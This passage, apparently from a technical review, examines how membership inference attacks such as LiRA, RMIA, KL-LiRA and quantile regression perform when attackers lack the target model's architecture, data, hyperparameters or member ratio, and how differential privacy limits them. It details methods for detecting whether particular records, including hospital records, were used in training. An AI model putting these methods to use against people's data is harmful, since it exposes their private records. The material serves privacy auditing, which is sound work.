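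Carlini and colleagues also attacked public CIFAR-10 classifiers that another developer had trained. Against a ResNet-34, the attack found 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1% when the reference models had the same architecture, and 4% when they were the smaller ResNet-18 or the larger ResNet-50. The researchers trained their reference models with the developer's own code, so the test shows only the effect of getting the architecture wrong. Attacking a closed service would be harder because the attacker wouldn't have that code.

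These small losses may not hold for other kinds of training. On fine-tuned image classifiers, Pradhan and colleagues found that guessing the wrong architecture cut the TPR at the same FPR by nearly 93%. An auditor should treat architecture as a minor detail only if the reference and target architectures are closely related and the developer trained the target from scratch.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran a similar architecture test for RMIA. They attacked a wide residual network of width 2 with one IN and one OUT model, and varied the architecture of both models. All attacks did best when this architecture was similar to the target's. RMIA beat the others throughout, and a mismatch widened its lead in AUC by up to 3%. This is limited evidence that RMIA is more robust, because two reference models are far too few for LiRA even when their architecture matches the target's. We can't tell from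 this test whether a wrong architecture would also hurt LiRA more than RMIA when LiRA uses 64 or more models.

An attacker can also make several wrong guesses at once. Lassila and colleagues attacked graph neural networks using reference models with a different architecture from the targets. The reference models were trained with Adam on 50% of the data, while the targets used SGD with momentum on 35%. Every attack the researchers tried became weaker, including their own. They tuned the hyperparameters separately for each combination of model and optimizer, so the reference models were still good despite the mismatch.

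### Training the reference models on other data

In most experiments, the attacker draws the reference models' training sets from a pool that contains the target's training set. A real outsider usually has different records. To find out whether this matters, Carlini and colleagues used CINIC-10, which combines the CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They trained each model on 50,000 images, used 128 OUT models, and compared three situations:

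- The attacker samples from all of CINIC-10, so the reference models share some training images with the target.
- The attacker samples from CINIC-10 but has none of the target's training images.
- The target trains on CIFAR-10, and the attacker has only the ImageNet images.

The attack did equally well in the first two situations. An outsider can therefore train reference models on fresh records from the same population instead of the target's own records. However, the training sets were small compared with the pool. Two random sets of 50,000 from 270,000 images share less than a fifth of their images, so there was little overlap to remove. In the more common design, each model trains on half the pool and the overlap is much larger. Jälkö and colleagues showed that this overlap makes the measured variance too small.

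In the third situation, the attack found fewer members at low FPR, but its AUC was much higher. Carlini and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

The choice of non-members may be the cause. The target trained on 50,000 of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, which leaves only 10,000 non-members from the same source. If the test also included ImageNet images as non-members, many of them would have been easy to reject, because reference models trained on ImageNet should be more confident about them than a target trained on CIFAR-10. This would raise the AUC. But the target would be more confident than the reference models about the CIFAR-10 non-members, which would push some of them to the top of the ranking and lower the TPR at low FPR.

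An experiment by Zarifzadeh and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They also attacked CIFAR-10 targets using reference models trained on CINIC-10, but took every test record from CIFAR-10. Here, offline RMIA's AUC fell. The table compares it with the results for reference models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Reference models | AUC, CIFAR-10 references | AUC, CINIC-10 references | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CIFAR-10 references | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CINIC-10 references |
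|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 64.8% | 1.19% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 66.1% | 1.71% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 71.0% | 66.8% | 2.91% | 0.22% |

The AUC drops by only about four points and stays well above the LOSS attack's 58.2%, but the TPR drops by 92% to 95%. With four reference models and 25,000 members, the attack finds about 55 members instead of about 730. This pattern is expected when errors differ from record to record. The overall ranking changes little, but enough non-members get top scores that the attack misses most of the members a matched attack would find.

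Zarifzadeh and colleagues conclude that RMIA "remains effective" with reference models already trained on another dataset, so the attacker would not have to train any. That conclusion is fair for showing that a model leaks, but much too optimistic for identifying members reliably. The mismatch may even have been mild, because CINIC-10 contains the CIFAR-10 images, so the reference models could have trained on data partly like the target's.

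RMIA's AUC was up to 25% higher than offline LiRA's in this test, but offline LiRA did little better than random guessing even with matched data. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, both attacks found 0.06% of members with one reference model. With four reference models, LiRA found 0.03%, compared with 0.97% when the data matched.

### Non-members from another distribution

The records under test can also come from a different source than the training data, for example when someone tries to reconstruct that data by generating a very large number of candidates and filtering them with a membership test. Nearly all the candidates are non-members, and most look unlike the training data.

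Zarifzadeh and colleagues simulated this with targets and 127 OUT models trained on CIFAR-10. The members were CIFAR-10 images, and the non-members came from CINIC-10. RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than LiRA's and Attack R's, and LiRA did little better than guessing. When the non-members were pure noise, RMIA's AUC was at least 61% higher than theirs, and LiRA did much worse than guessing.

They also varied the share of non-members that came from CINIC-10. As it rose, AUC increased for RMIA and the LOSS attack and decreased for the other two attacks. The TPR at zero FPR fell for all four, although RMIA's stayed the highest. Most of the unusual images are easy to reject, but a few score so high that excluding them requires a higher threshold, which fewer members pass.

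Offline LiRA did little better than guessing on ordinary non-members, so its near-guessing AUC on the CINIC-10 images is at most a small drop. If the reference models match the target, the target's output on an unusual non-member is another draw from that record's OUT distribution, so the offline test should treat it like any other non-member and its AUC should stay about the same. An AUC far below guessing, as with noise, means that something has gone wrong, because a correctly fitted OUT distribution would not give non-members systematically high scores.

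RMIA's advantage probably comes from its correction for missing IN models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute it to the comparison with population records, but that comparison cannot reverse the order of two records. For these tests they set the scaling parameter a to 0, which makes Pr(x) equal to (OUT mean + 1)/2. Suppose the target and the reference models all give an unusual non-member a confidence of 0.3. Its ratio, the target's confidence divided by Pr(x), is 0.3/0.65 = 0.46. A typical non-member, to which they all give 0.9, has a ratio of 0.9/0.95 = 0.95. Without the correction, both ratios would be 1. The correction therefore ranks low-confidence records lower, which helps when those records are mostly non-members.

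An attack may reach a high AUC in such a test only by telling two kinds of data apart, so the score does not show that the model has memorised anything. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses noisy images as non-members in a CIFAR-10 experiment. These images have higher losses than ordinary non-members, so they are easier to distinguish from members even without memorisation. Zarifzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that results with outside non-members cannot be compared directly with those of the standard membership game.

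An auditor may still have to use non-members from elsewhere if the developer of a finished model used all the suitable records for training. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) addresses this case. Its method uses the available non-members to learn how a non-member's score depends on its content, then applies that relationship to data like the training set to estimate the scores that matching non-members would have received. The method requires this relationship to be the same for both kinds of data.

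A mixed pool causes a further problem for the online attack, because the attacker trains the reference models on that pool. When Golbari and colleagues added images from another source to a CINIC-10 pool, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.01% fell from 7.59% to 3.73%.

### Testing a class the reference models never saw

The data mismatch is most extreme when the attacker has no examples of the class being tested. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, motivated by audits for child sexual abuse material. Model developers and law enforcement want to know whether a model was trained on such material. The law severely restricts who may hold it, so an auditor cannot collect it to train reference models, even if the police can supply a few records to test. Similar gaps can arise with medical records or a company's private data.

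The experiment simulated the problem with harmless images from CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes were merged into 20. The target was a ResNet-50 trained on half of the data. The attacker had the other half, except for one class, and had to identify which images of that class were in the target's training data. The attack was offline LiRA with 16 reference models and a global variance.

LiRA lost most of its power and did about as well as the LOSS attack, sometimes worse. A classifier that has never seen a frog labelled "frog" gives that label a probability close to zero for every image. Suppose all the reference models give it 0.0001 (φ ≈ −9.2). A target trained on frogs may give 0.6 (φ = 0.4) to a frog image it hasn't seen and 0.98 (φ = 3.9) to one it trained on. Both outputs are so far above the OUT mean that LiRA flags both images. LiRA can then rank the frogs only by the target's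 own confidence, as the LOSS attack does.

RMIA often did worse than LiRA, even though Thaker and colleagues gave it an advantage by letting it use non-members from the unseen class as population records. Dividing by a reference average close to zero greatly exaggerates the target's confidence, and small differences between tiny averages then determine the ranking. If the reference models average 0.0001 on one frog and 0.00002 on another, the second frog's ratio is five times as high for the same target output. The offline correction can prevent this when a is well below 1, because it replaces the tiny average with a nearly constant (1 − a)/2, but then RMIA also ranks the frogs by the target's confidence alone.

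Quantile regression worked better, because what it learns about thresholds from other classes can partly apply to a new one. Thaker and colleagues changed its score to the gap between the target's two highest raw outputs, so the score does not depend on the correct label. LiRA became even weaker when given a score of this kind.

On CIFAR-100, quantile regression found 3.8% of the unseen class's members at an FPR of 1%, averaged over the 20 classes. LiRA found 1.4%, barely more than the 1% expected from guessing. The difference was elevenfold for one class. But each class had only 500 non-members, so an FPR of 1% means five false positives, and single-class results are noisier than the average. On CINIC-10, quantile regression had only a small advantage.

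The approach also worked with far less data. For a model trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, quantile regression found about 3.8% of the members of unseen classes at an FPR of 1%, whether the attacker had no images from 100 of the classes or from 900. An attacker with ten images of every class did no better, with a TPR of 3.9% over all classes, compared with 9.0% for an attacker with about 400 per class.

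Thaker and colleagues ran similar tests on Texas hospital records and on a GPT-2 model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, leaving out a tenth of the classes each time. At an FPR of 1%, quantile regression found up to twice as many members as RMIA on the hospital records and up to six times as many on the posts. It also had the higher AUC on both. The AUC results for images were mixed, with RMIA doing better than quantile regression on the ten-class dataset.

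These figures measure how well each attack ranks the records, because the researchers set the thresholds using non-members from the unseen class, which the auditor in their scenario would not have. They prove that quantile regression keeps its intended FPR on new data if the ratio between the densities of the new and old data is a linear function of the features that the attack has learned. When they estimated these ratios, a linear function fitted worst on CINIC-10, where the attack had the smallest advantage, and best on ImageNet. This is a limited test, because it covers only three datasets and the estimates used only two dimensions of the features.

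An auditor who cannot obtain any examples of a class should therefore use quantile regression for that class, but should treat a negative result as only weak evidence that an example was not in the training data. In the image experiments, the attack missed about 96% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

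## Choosing learning rate and batch size when they are unknown

An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly still has to set the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many records go into each step). Pradhan and colleagues show that, on fine-tuned image classifiers, the attacker can find suitable values by matching the reference models' outputs to the target's. LiRA then finds nearly as many members as it would with the true values, but the attacker has to train about three and a half times as many models. Tuning the reference models for accuracy instead takes far more compute and finds only a quarter as many members.

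### Three attackers

The targets were few-shot models, which are large pretrained networks fine-tuned on a small dataset. Pradhan and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both pretrained on a very large image collection, and fine-tuned them on 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In most experiments they trained only a new last layer, but in one they also trained small adapter layers inside the network.

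Each target's learning rate and batch size came from an automated search of 20 trials. Each trial trained a model on 70% of the target's training set and measured its accuracy on the other 30%. The search covered learning rates from 10^−7 to 10^−2 and batch sizes from 10 up to the whole training set. All models trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and the attacker knew this number.

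They then attacked the targets with online LiRA, using 128 reference models, or 64 for the models with adapters. They repeated each attack ten times with new training sets and compared three attackers:

- The informed attacker trains every reference model with the target's own learning rate and batch size.
- ACC-LiRA runs the 20-trial search separately for each reference model, so each model gets the values that make it most accurate.
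- KL-LiRA runs the search for only a few reference models and treats the results as candidates. It picks the candidate whose outputs look most like the target's and uses it for all the reference models.

### How KL-LiRA compares outputs

For each candidate, the attacker trains N reference models. The attacker then runs each of these models, and the target, on all the records in that reference model's training set. This gives two collections of outputs, which the attacker summarises as two Gaussians. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

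KL = ½ × [(μ_R − μ_T)² / σ_R² + σ_T² / σ_R² − ln(σ_T² / σ_R²) − 1],

where μ_T and σ_T are the target's mean and standard deviation, and μ_R and σ_R are the reference model's. It is zero when the two Gaussians are identical. The attacker averages it over the N models and chooses the candidate with the lowest average.

Suppose the target's outputs have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. One candidate produces a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so its divergence is

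½ × [0.04/2.56 + 2.25/2.56 − ln(2.25/2.56) − 1] ≈ 0.01.

Another candidate produces a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and its divergence is

½ × [1 + 2.25 − ln(2.25) − 1] ≈ 0.72.

The attacker chooses the candidate with 0.01.

LiRA's Gaussian describes how one record's output varies between models, while KL-LiRA's describes how one model's outputs vary between records. A reference model could therefore match the target's mean and variance but be confident about different images from the target. Comparing the two models' Gaussians cannot detect errors that vary between records and cancel out on average, and these errors damage the ranking most.

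The published algorithm also compares the two models on records that were all in the reference model's training set, though only about half were in the target's. Suppose that, with the right learning rate and batch size, φ averages 5 on training records and 3 on other records, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on both. Across the compared records, the target's φ then has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the correct candidate gets a divergence of 0.26. A candidate that fits its training records less closely, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, would get a divergence of zero and be chosen instead.

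This bias seems to have done little harm in the experiments, since KL-LiRA chose learning rates similar to the target's. It could matter more for models that fit their training data very closely. An attacker with fresh data can avoid it by comparing the models on records that neither has trained on.

### Results on fine-tuned models

At an FPR of 0.1%, KL-LiRA's average TPR was nearly equal to the informed attacker's, while ACC-LiRA's was only 25% of the informed attacker's. But on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 50 images per class from CIFAR-10, KL-LiRA's TPR was only 88% of the informed attacker's. On a network with weaker pretraining it was 85%, although all three attacks found more members there.

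Pradhan and colleagues suspect that ACC-LiRA does badly because each of its reference models has a different learning rate and batch size. In their plots, the IN and OUT distributions are much wider for ACC-LiRA than for the other two attacks, which makes IN harder to tell from OUT.

For records like the odd dog, varying the settings would lower the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 28% to 7% if it added variation with a standard deviation of 1.2, independent for each record. Pradhan and colleagues also measured a loss of three quarters. The calculation assumes that the records respond differently to a change of settings, since a shift shared by all of them would not change their ranking.

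ACC-LiRA copies the developer's procedure exactly, including the hyperparameter search. Its wide distributions correctly reflect the uncertainty of an attacker who doesn't know which values the developer's search found. KL-LiRA does better because it uses information about those values in the target's outputs. KL-LiRA needed at least 16 candidates to choose from to reach its full power, so giving all the reference models the same settings is not enough by itself.

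Even so, on one set of CIFAR-10 models, ACC-LiRA with badly tuned reference models found more members at low FPR than three attacks that train no reference models, including quantile regression.

The ratios between the attacks are more informative than the TPRs themselves, because Pradhan and colleagues drew about half of the same limited pool for each training set, which makes models look more vulnerable than they are. Jälkö and colleagues confirmed this bias on a similar vision transformer fine-tuned on pathology images. Sharing a pool may also exaggerate ACC-LiRA's disadvantage. It reduces the variation from different training records, which is most of the informed attacker's variation, but probably reduces the variation from different settings less.

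### What the search costs

With M reference models, C candidates, T trials in each search and N comparison models for each candidate, Pradhan and colleagues give the total number of models to train for KL-LiRA as

(C × T) + C × (N − 1) + M − N.

The first term is the number of models trained during the searches. Each search already produces one model with the candidate's settings, so the comparison needs only N − 1 more models per candidate. The N models trained with the winning candidate's settings also serve as reference models, which leaves M − N to train.

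In a test on CIFAR-100, 16 candidates with one comparison model each were enough to match a search over all available candidates. With 20 trials and 128 reference models, the total is 320 + 127 = 447 training runs. ACC-LiRA requires a separate search for every reference model, for a total of 128 × 20 = 2,560 runs.

| Attacker | Models to train | Average TPR at 0.1% FPR, relative to the informed attacker |
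|---|---|---|
| Informed | 128 | 100% |
| KL-LiRA | 447 | Nearly 100% |
| ACC-LiRA | 2,560 | 25% |

If each model takes six minutes to train, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Carlini and colleagues did, 447 models would take about 45 hours, compared with 13 hours for 128. The formula may give slightly too few models, because the search trains its models on only 70% of each training set and the attacker may have to train 16 more comparison models on the full sets.

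The paper contains a larger discrepancy that this does not explain. Pradhan and colleagues estimate that if plain LiRA needs 256 reference models, KL-LiRA needs at least about 1,000, but their formula gives 320 + 0 + 255 = 575 for 16 candidates with one comparison model each. Reaching 1,000 would take about 37 candidates, or about 29 comparison models for each of the 16, and they do not say what they assumed. The formula is the better basis for a budget because each term is explicit. But the figure of 16 candidates comes from one dataset and one network, so an auditor should allow for more.

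An attacker with several targets can reuse the searches and the comparison models. In the worst case, each of the 16 candidates is needed for at least one target, and the attacker trains 128 models with each candidate. By the same formula, the total is then 2,352 models regardless of the number of targets, which is still fewer than ACC-LiRA needs.

KL-LiRA also needs more queries than plain LiRA when the attacker is testing only one person's record. Plain LiRA can query the target on that record alone, but KL-LiRA needs the target's outputs on at least one whole reference training set, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class.

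### Models trained from scratch and unknown epochs

Pradhan and colleagues ran a smaller test on models trained from scratch to recognise handwritten digits. They attacked 100 networks, each with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, using 99 reference models per network. KL-LiRA matched the informed attacker at low FPR and beat ACC-LiRA. This suggests that the method does not depend on fine-tuning, but results from such tiny networks are weak evidence about large ones trained from scratch.

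KL-LiRA did less well when the attacker also had to guess the number of epochs. On vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, Pradhan and colleagues let the search choose any number from 1 to 200. They describe the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% as "0.62× lower" than with a known number of epochs, which could mean a drop of either 38% or 62%. KL-LiRA was still better than ACC-LiRA.

A likely reason is that different settings can produce outputs with the same mean and variance. A model trained for many epochs at a low learning rate may match one trained briefly at a higher rate on both measures, but fit the unusual records more closely. If so, the problem would get worse with each additional unknown setting, because KL-LiRA matches only those two numbers.

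### Matching the target on each record

Du and colleagues avoid this limitation by training their imitations to reproduce the target's output on every record. For each record, their training loss is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the imitation's and the target's log-probabilities for all the labels. The correct label and the most likely wrong label get the most weight, about a quarter of the total each when there are ten classes.

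Imitating the target in this way helps considerably. In an offline test on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues found 3.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.5% using ordinary reference models and the same scoring rule. They did not set out to test unknown learning rates, so it is still unclear whether imitation makes the search unnecessary.

Their method of checking the imitations is useful for any attack with reference models. For each record, they compute a residual, the number of reference standard deviations the target's φ lies above the reference mean, using the IN models for members and the OUT models for non-members. If the reference models behave like the target, the residuals follow a standard Gaussian. On CIFAR-100, the residuals from the imitations were much closer to this distribution than those from ordinary reference models.

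An auditor with some known non-members can run the same check after choosing a learning rate and batch size. An average residual above 0 suggests an error shared by all records, which a higher threshold can correct. A standard deviation well above 1 suggests that the errors differ between records, so changing the threshold won't correct them. The check needs dozens of OUT models, because poor estimates of the mean and variance would increase the spread of the residuals even if the OUT models were trained exactly like the target.

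### Why a wrong architecture hurt so much

In the experiments above, the attacker knew which pretrained network the developer had used. When Pradhan and colleagues trained the reference models from a different network, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell by nearly 93% for both KL-LiRA and ACC-LiRA, though KL-LiRA still found 75% more members. But when Carlini and colleagues attacked a public ResNet-34, the TPR fell by only a fifth when the reference models were a smaller or larger ResNet.

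How much the architectures differ probably explains part of this conflict. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023), Bertran and colleagues attacked plain convolutional networks and wide residual networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Guessing the wrong architecture within the same family usually made little difference to LiRA, but guessing a more distant one could weaken it significantly. They used only four reference models, so this is a rough test. Pradhan and colleagues' two main networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, differ more than two ResNets of different sizes do.

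However, a model's family does not always predict how much a change of architecture will affect an attack. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tests two new attacks, one of them built on LiRA, against models trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. Replacing ResNet-50 with VGG16, an older design from another family, had minimal effect, but using MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, caused a notable drop in attack performance. The paper attributes this drop to the way MobileNetV2 repeatedly widens and narrows its layers.

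Fine-tuning probably explains much of the rest. When the developer trains only the last layer, the frozen pretrained network turns each image into a list of features for that layer. Another pretrained network computes different features, so an image that is unusual for one may be typical for the other. An attacker who guesses the wrong architecture also has the wrong pretrained weights. Networks trained from scratch on the same kind of images at least learn their features from similar data. A test with one architecture and two sets of pretrained weights would show how much the weights matter, but none of these papers reports one.

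An auditor of a fine-tuned model should therefore find out which pretrained network the developer started from before using compute to choose a learning rate. If that is impossible, it makes sense to try several popular networks. KL-LiRA's comparison might help choose between them, but Pradhan and colleagues did not test this.

### Does hiding the hyperparameters protect anyone?

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that keeping hyperparameters secret gives no additional privacy to a model trained without differential privacy. Their main experiments support this for the learning rate and batch size, provided the attacker knows the architecture, the number of epochs and the data distribution, and has enough compute to train several hundred models.

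The experiments also favoured the attacker because the developer and the attacker ran the same search over the same ranges on similar data, so the candidates were likely to include settings close to the target's. A developer who chooses values by hand, or prefers fast training to the highest accuracy, might use settings that no candidate resembles. The reference models' training sets also overlapped with the target's, and Pradhan and colleagues leave open how well KL-LiRA would work with separate data or data from another distribution.

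The conclusion does not extend to every training choice. Hiding the number of epochs weakened KL-LiRA, and hiding the architecture nearly defeated it. But this secrecy is weak protection, because it lasts only until someone guesses the details or the developer publishes them. An internal auditor should use the true settings and not count their secrecy as a safeguard. An outside auditor who had to guess them should report the result as a lower bound on the leak.

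### Differential privacy

DP-SGD limits each record's influence (clipping) and adds noise, which weakens all of these attacks whatever the attacker knows about the settings. When Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned models with a version of DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10^−5, none of the three attacks came close to the theoretical upper bound on TPR. At ε = 1, the attacks did little better than guessing.

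With differential privacy, hiding the hyperparameters made some difference. The informed attacker was the strongest, followed by KL-LiRA and then ACC-LiRA. KL-LiRA's average TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 1.4 times ACC-LiRA's, compared with about four times without differential privacy. An attacker who didn't know the hyperparameters also had to search for one more value, the clipping limit.

Much weaker settings can stop LiRA. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* gives results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The noise level is a multiple of the clipping limit, and random guessing would give a TPR of 0.1%.

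| Training | ε | Model accuracy | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 90% | 8.45% |
| Clipping only | None | 82% | 1.36% |
| Noise level 0.2 | Over 1,000 | 49% | 0.29% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 31 | 36% | 0.21% |
| Noise level 1.0 | 4 | 30% | 0.14% |

Clipping alone cuts the attack's TPR by more than four fifths, although it provides no formal guarantee. Increasing the noise makes the model much worse, and a model that has learned little about its training data can leak little about it. These results therefore do not show that the noise protects records better than training a poor model would.

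Carlini and colleagues found a case with a smaller loss of accuracy. With a noise level of 0.2 and the two larger clipping limits they tried, their CIFAR-10 networks were still 74% to 77% accurate, and the attack did no better than chance. Without noise, the same networks were 84% and 79% accurate.

It is surprising that such large values of ε work. Differential privacy without the allowance δ limits an attacker's chance of winning the membership game to 1/(1 + e^−ε). This is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 but more than 99.9% for ε = 7, which is almost no guarantee. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the success of large ε to practical attackers knowing less than the formal guarantee assumes. The guarantee has to hold against someone who knows every training record except the one being tested. A practical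 attacker might know only a pool of records from which the developer drew half at random, as in most LiRA experiments.

Lowy and colleagues define a weaker privacy guarantee against this practical attacker and calculate it for two simple private algorithms. One is the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random, favouring those with low loss. For some datasets, ε = 7.5 against the all-knowing attacker corresponds to ε of about 0.1 against the practical one, who can then guess membership correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

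The advantage shrinks when the data contain outliers, which are often the records an auditor worries about most. The calculation also does not cover DP-SGD, which adds noise over many training steps, so it is only a plausible explanation for the results above. An insider who knows nearly all the training records would not be limited in the way a practical attacker is. A near-zero TPR at ε = 8 therefore does not prove that no attacker could do better.

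### Tuning on private data

The search for a learning rate can itself leak information. Every trial uses the training records, so the privacy guarantee should account for all the trials, even if the developer releases only the final model. Including them makes the guarantee much weaker, and according to Pradhan and colleagues, work that reports the best results usually omits this accounting.

They tested whether this leak is large enough to detect by using KL-LiRA and ACC-LiRA to compare targets tuned on their own training data with targets tuned on separate data from the same population. Three comparisons showed a significantly higher TPR for targets tuned on their own training data, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All three involved ACC-LiRA and models trained without differential privacy.

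Pradhan and colleagues take this as a sign that the known bounds on leakage from tuning are too pessimistic, but they note that finding no difference does not show that there is none. The test is least informative for the models trained with differential privacy, where the attacks find so few members that they could easily miss a small extra leak. A developer who states a value of ε should still count the tuning trials, or tune on data that needs no protection.

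## When the share of members, or the whole setup, is unknown

An attacker who does not know the member ratio will probably train the reference models on the wrong number of records. When Golbari and colleagues tested a moderate error of this kind, LiRA found a quarter fewer members at an FPR of 0.01%. When the attacker was also wrong about the hyperparameters and the data, LiRA found 67% to 90% fewer. ImpMIA, their own attack, needs no reference models and found two to five times as many members as LiRA in that situation. But it requires the target's weights, and the LiRA attacker in these experiments did not try to adapt the reference models to the target.

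### What the member ratio changes

In the usual online design, each reference model trains on half of the pool, which suits only a target that also trained on about half. Suppose the pool contains 50,000 records and the target trained on 5,000 of them. An attacker who assumes a member ratio of one half trains each reference model on 25,000 records, five times as many as the target. The extra data tends to make these models more confident than the target about records they did not train on.

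Suppose, with invented numbers, that OUT models trained on 25,000 records give the odd dog an average φ of 1.5, while OUT models trained on 5,000 give it an average of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target trained on 5,000 records, including the dog, and gives it a φ of 3, the correct tail probability is 0.6%. The oversized reference models give 6.7%, so an attacker aiming for an FPR of 1% fails to identify the dog as a member. For the typical truck, the error would be small, because 5,000 records may be enough for a model to learn what trucks look like. Changing the threshold cannot correct errors that vary between records. An attacker who trains the reference models on too few records makes the opposite error and gives non-members high scores.

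The reference models' training-set size has to match the target's, but the share of reference models trained on a given record does not. LiRA fits the IN and OUT Gaussians separately, so an unequal split only makes the one fitted to fewer models less precise. Suppose the target was trained on 5,000 records, and the attacker trains each of 256 models on 5,000 of the 50,000 records. Each record then has about 26 IN models and 230 OUT models, and with so few IN models, the IN Gaussian needs a global variance.

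*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) uses a design that keeps the even split at any realistic training-set size. It tests 5,000 records, and each of its 50 reference models trains on a random half of them and fills the rest of its training set with other records. In the example above, the attacker could also split the pool into five groups of 10,000 and train a separate set of reference models on halves of each group. This takes five times as many models, but each trains on a fifth as many records, so the total compute is about the same.

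The member ratio, r, also affects the RMIA score itself. Online RMIA gives IN and OUT models equal weight, which assumes that r is one half. In the Bayesian version that Lassila and colleagues derive, a ratio of 10% would change the average to 0.1 × IN mean + 0.9 × OUT mean. The attacker can change these weights without retraining any models. The Bayesian score also contains the term log(r/(1−r)), which adds the same amount to every record's score (0 at one half, −2.2 at 10%) and so cannot change the ranking.

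Finally, the ratio affects precision, even when the reference models match the target perfectly.

An attacker can sometimes estimate the ratio from the target's accuracy. If the target classifies all its training records correctly and the attacker has fresh records from the same distribution, then

member ratio ≈ (accuracy on the pool − accuracy on fresh records) / (1 − accuracy on fresh records).

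If the target is right on 80% of fresh records and 82% of the pool, the pool's member ratio is about 0.02/0.20 = 10%. With 10,000 fresh records, this estimate has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The estimate fails if the pool contains records from another source, because the target is usually less accurate on those.

### How the ImpMIA experiments removed the attacker's knowledge

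Golbari and colleagues trained each target, a ResNet-18, on 25,000 images for 400 epochs. They used 256 reference models and averaged every result over five targets. The table shows how they simulated each kind of ignorance. "Foreign" images come from a different dataset than the target's training images.

| What the attacker does not know | Pool | Training set of each reference model |
|---|---|---|
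| Nothing (full knowledge) | 50,000 images | 25,000 images |
| Hyperparameters | 50,000 images | 25,000 images, wrong hyperparameters |
| Data distribution | 30,000 images and 20,000 foreign ones | 25,000 from the mixed pool |
| Member ratio | 80,000 images | 40,000 images |
| All three | 30,000 images and 50,000 foreign ones | 40,000 from the mixed pool, wrong hyperparameters |

The attacker with the wrong hyperparameters trained all the reference models with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a batch size of 200 instead of 100, ten times the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 100 epochs instead of 400.

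In the test of the member ratio, the attacker assumed 50% when the true ratio was 31%, so the reference models trained on 60% more images than the target. This error is much smaller than the fivefold one in the example above. Golbari and colleagues ran this test only on CINIC-10, because the other datasets were too small.

The test of the data distribution also changed the amount of relevant training data. A reference model trained on half of the mixed pool gets about 15,000 images from the target's source, while the target was trained on 25,000, or 83% of the images from that source. The drop in attack performance in this test therefore reflects both the data from outside the target's source and the shortage of data from within it.

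### Results for LiRA and RMIA

The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%.

| | Full knowledge | Unknown hyperparameters | Mixed data | Unknown member ratio | All three unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| LiRA, online | 5.28% | 2.56% | 1.94% | Not tested | 0.55% |
| LiRA, offline | 1.94% | 0.98% | 0.04% | Not tested | 0.00% |
| RMIA, online | 1.48% | 1.65% | 0.34% | Not tested | 0.19% |
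| RMIA, offline | 3.47% | 1.89% | 0.56% | Not tested | 0.26% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| LiRA, online | 24.26% | 13.86% | 12.66% | Not tested | 7.90% |
| LiRA, offline | 5.88% | 5.43% | 0.00% | Not tested | 0.00% |
| RMIA, online | 14.69% | 6.49% | 10.83% | Not tested | 6.73% |
| RMIA, offline | 25.98% | 15.14% | 15.36% | Not tested | 7.35% |
| **CINIC-10** | | | | | |
| LiRA, online | 7.59% | 5.81% | 3.73% | 5.70% | 2.27% |
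| LiRA, offline | 2.59% | 1.69% | 0.31% | 0.41% | 0.04% |
| RMIA, online | 0.24% | 0.92% | 0.28% | 0.34% | 0.15% |
| RMIA, offline | 0.24% | 0.79% | 0.51% | 0.41% | 0.11% |

For online LiRA, the mixed pool reduced the TPR most on every dataset, by 48% to 63%. The wrong hyperparameters reduced it by 23% to 52%, and the wrong member ratio by 25%. On CINIC-10 the three effects roughly multiply. Applying them in that order to the original TPR gives 7.59% × 0.49 × 0.77 × 0.75 = 2.1%, close to LiRA's 2.27% with all three unknown.

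Using the wrong member ratio appears to hurt LiRA more at zero FPR, where its TPR fell from 5.03% to 2.82%. Pool size affects this metric, although Golbari and colleagues say it does not. The threshold has to exceed the highest score among 55,000 non-members instead of 25,000, which would lower TPR even with perfect reference models. An FPR of 0.01% gives a fairer comparison, because it allows two false positives in the smaller pool and five in the larger one, which are almost the same rate. TPR fell by 1.9 points there, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

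Judged by AUC, the attacks appear to improve with less knowledge. On CIFAR-10, online LiRA's AUC rose from 0.75 with full knowledge to 0.80 with none, while its TPR at an FPR of 0.01% fell by 90%. The AUC of an attack that applies one loss threshold to every record rose even more, from 0.59 to 0.76. The foreign images probably explain this, as they may have in Carlini and colleagues' CINIC-10 test. In the CIFAR-10 test, they make up 50,000 of the 55,000 non-members, so even a poor attack gets a high AUC by rejecting them.

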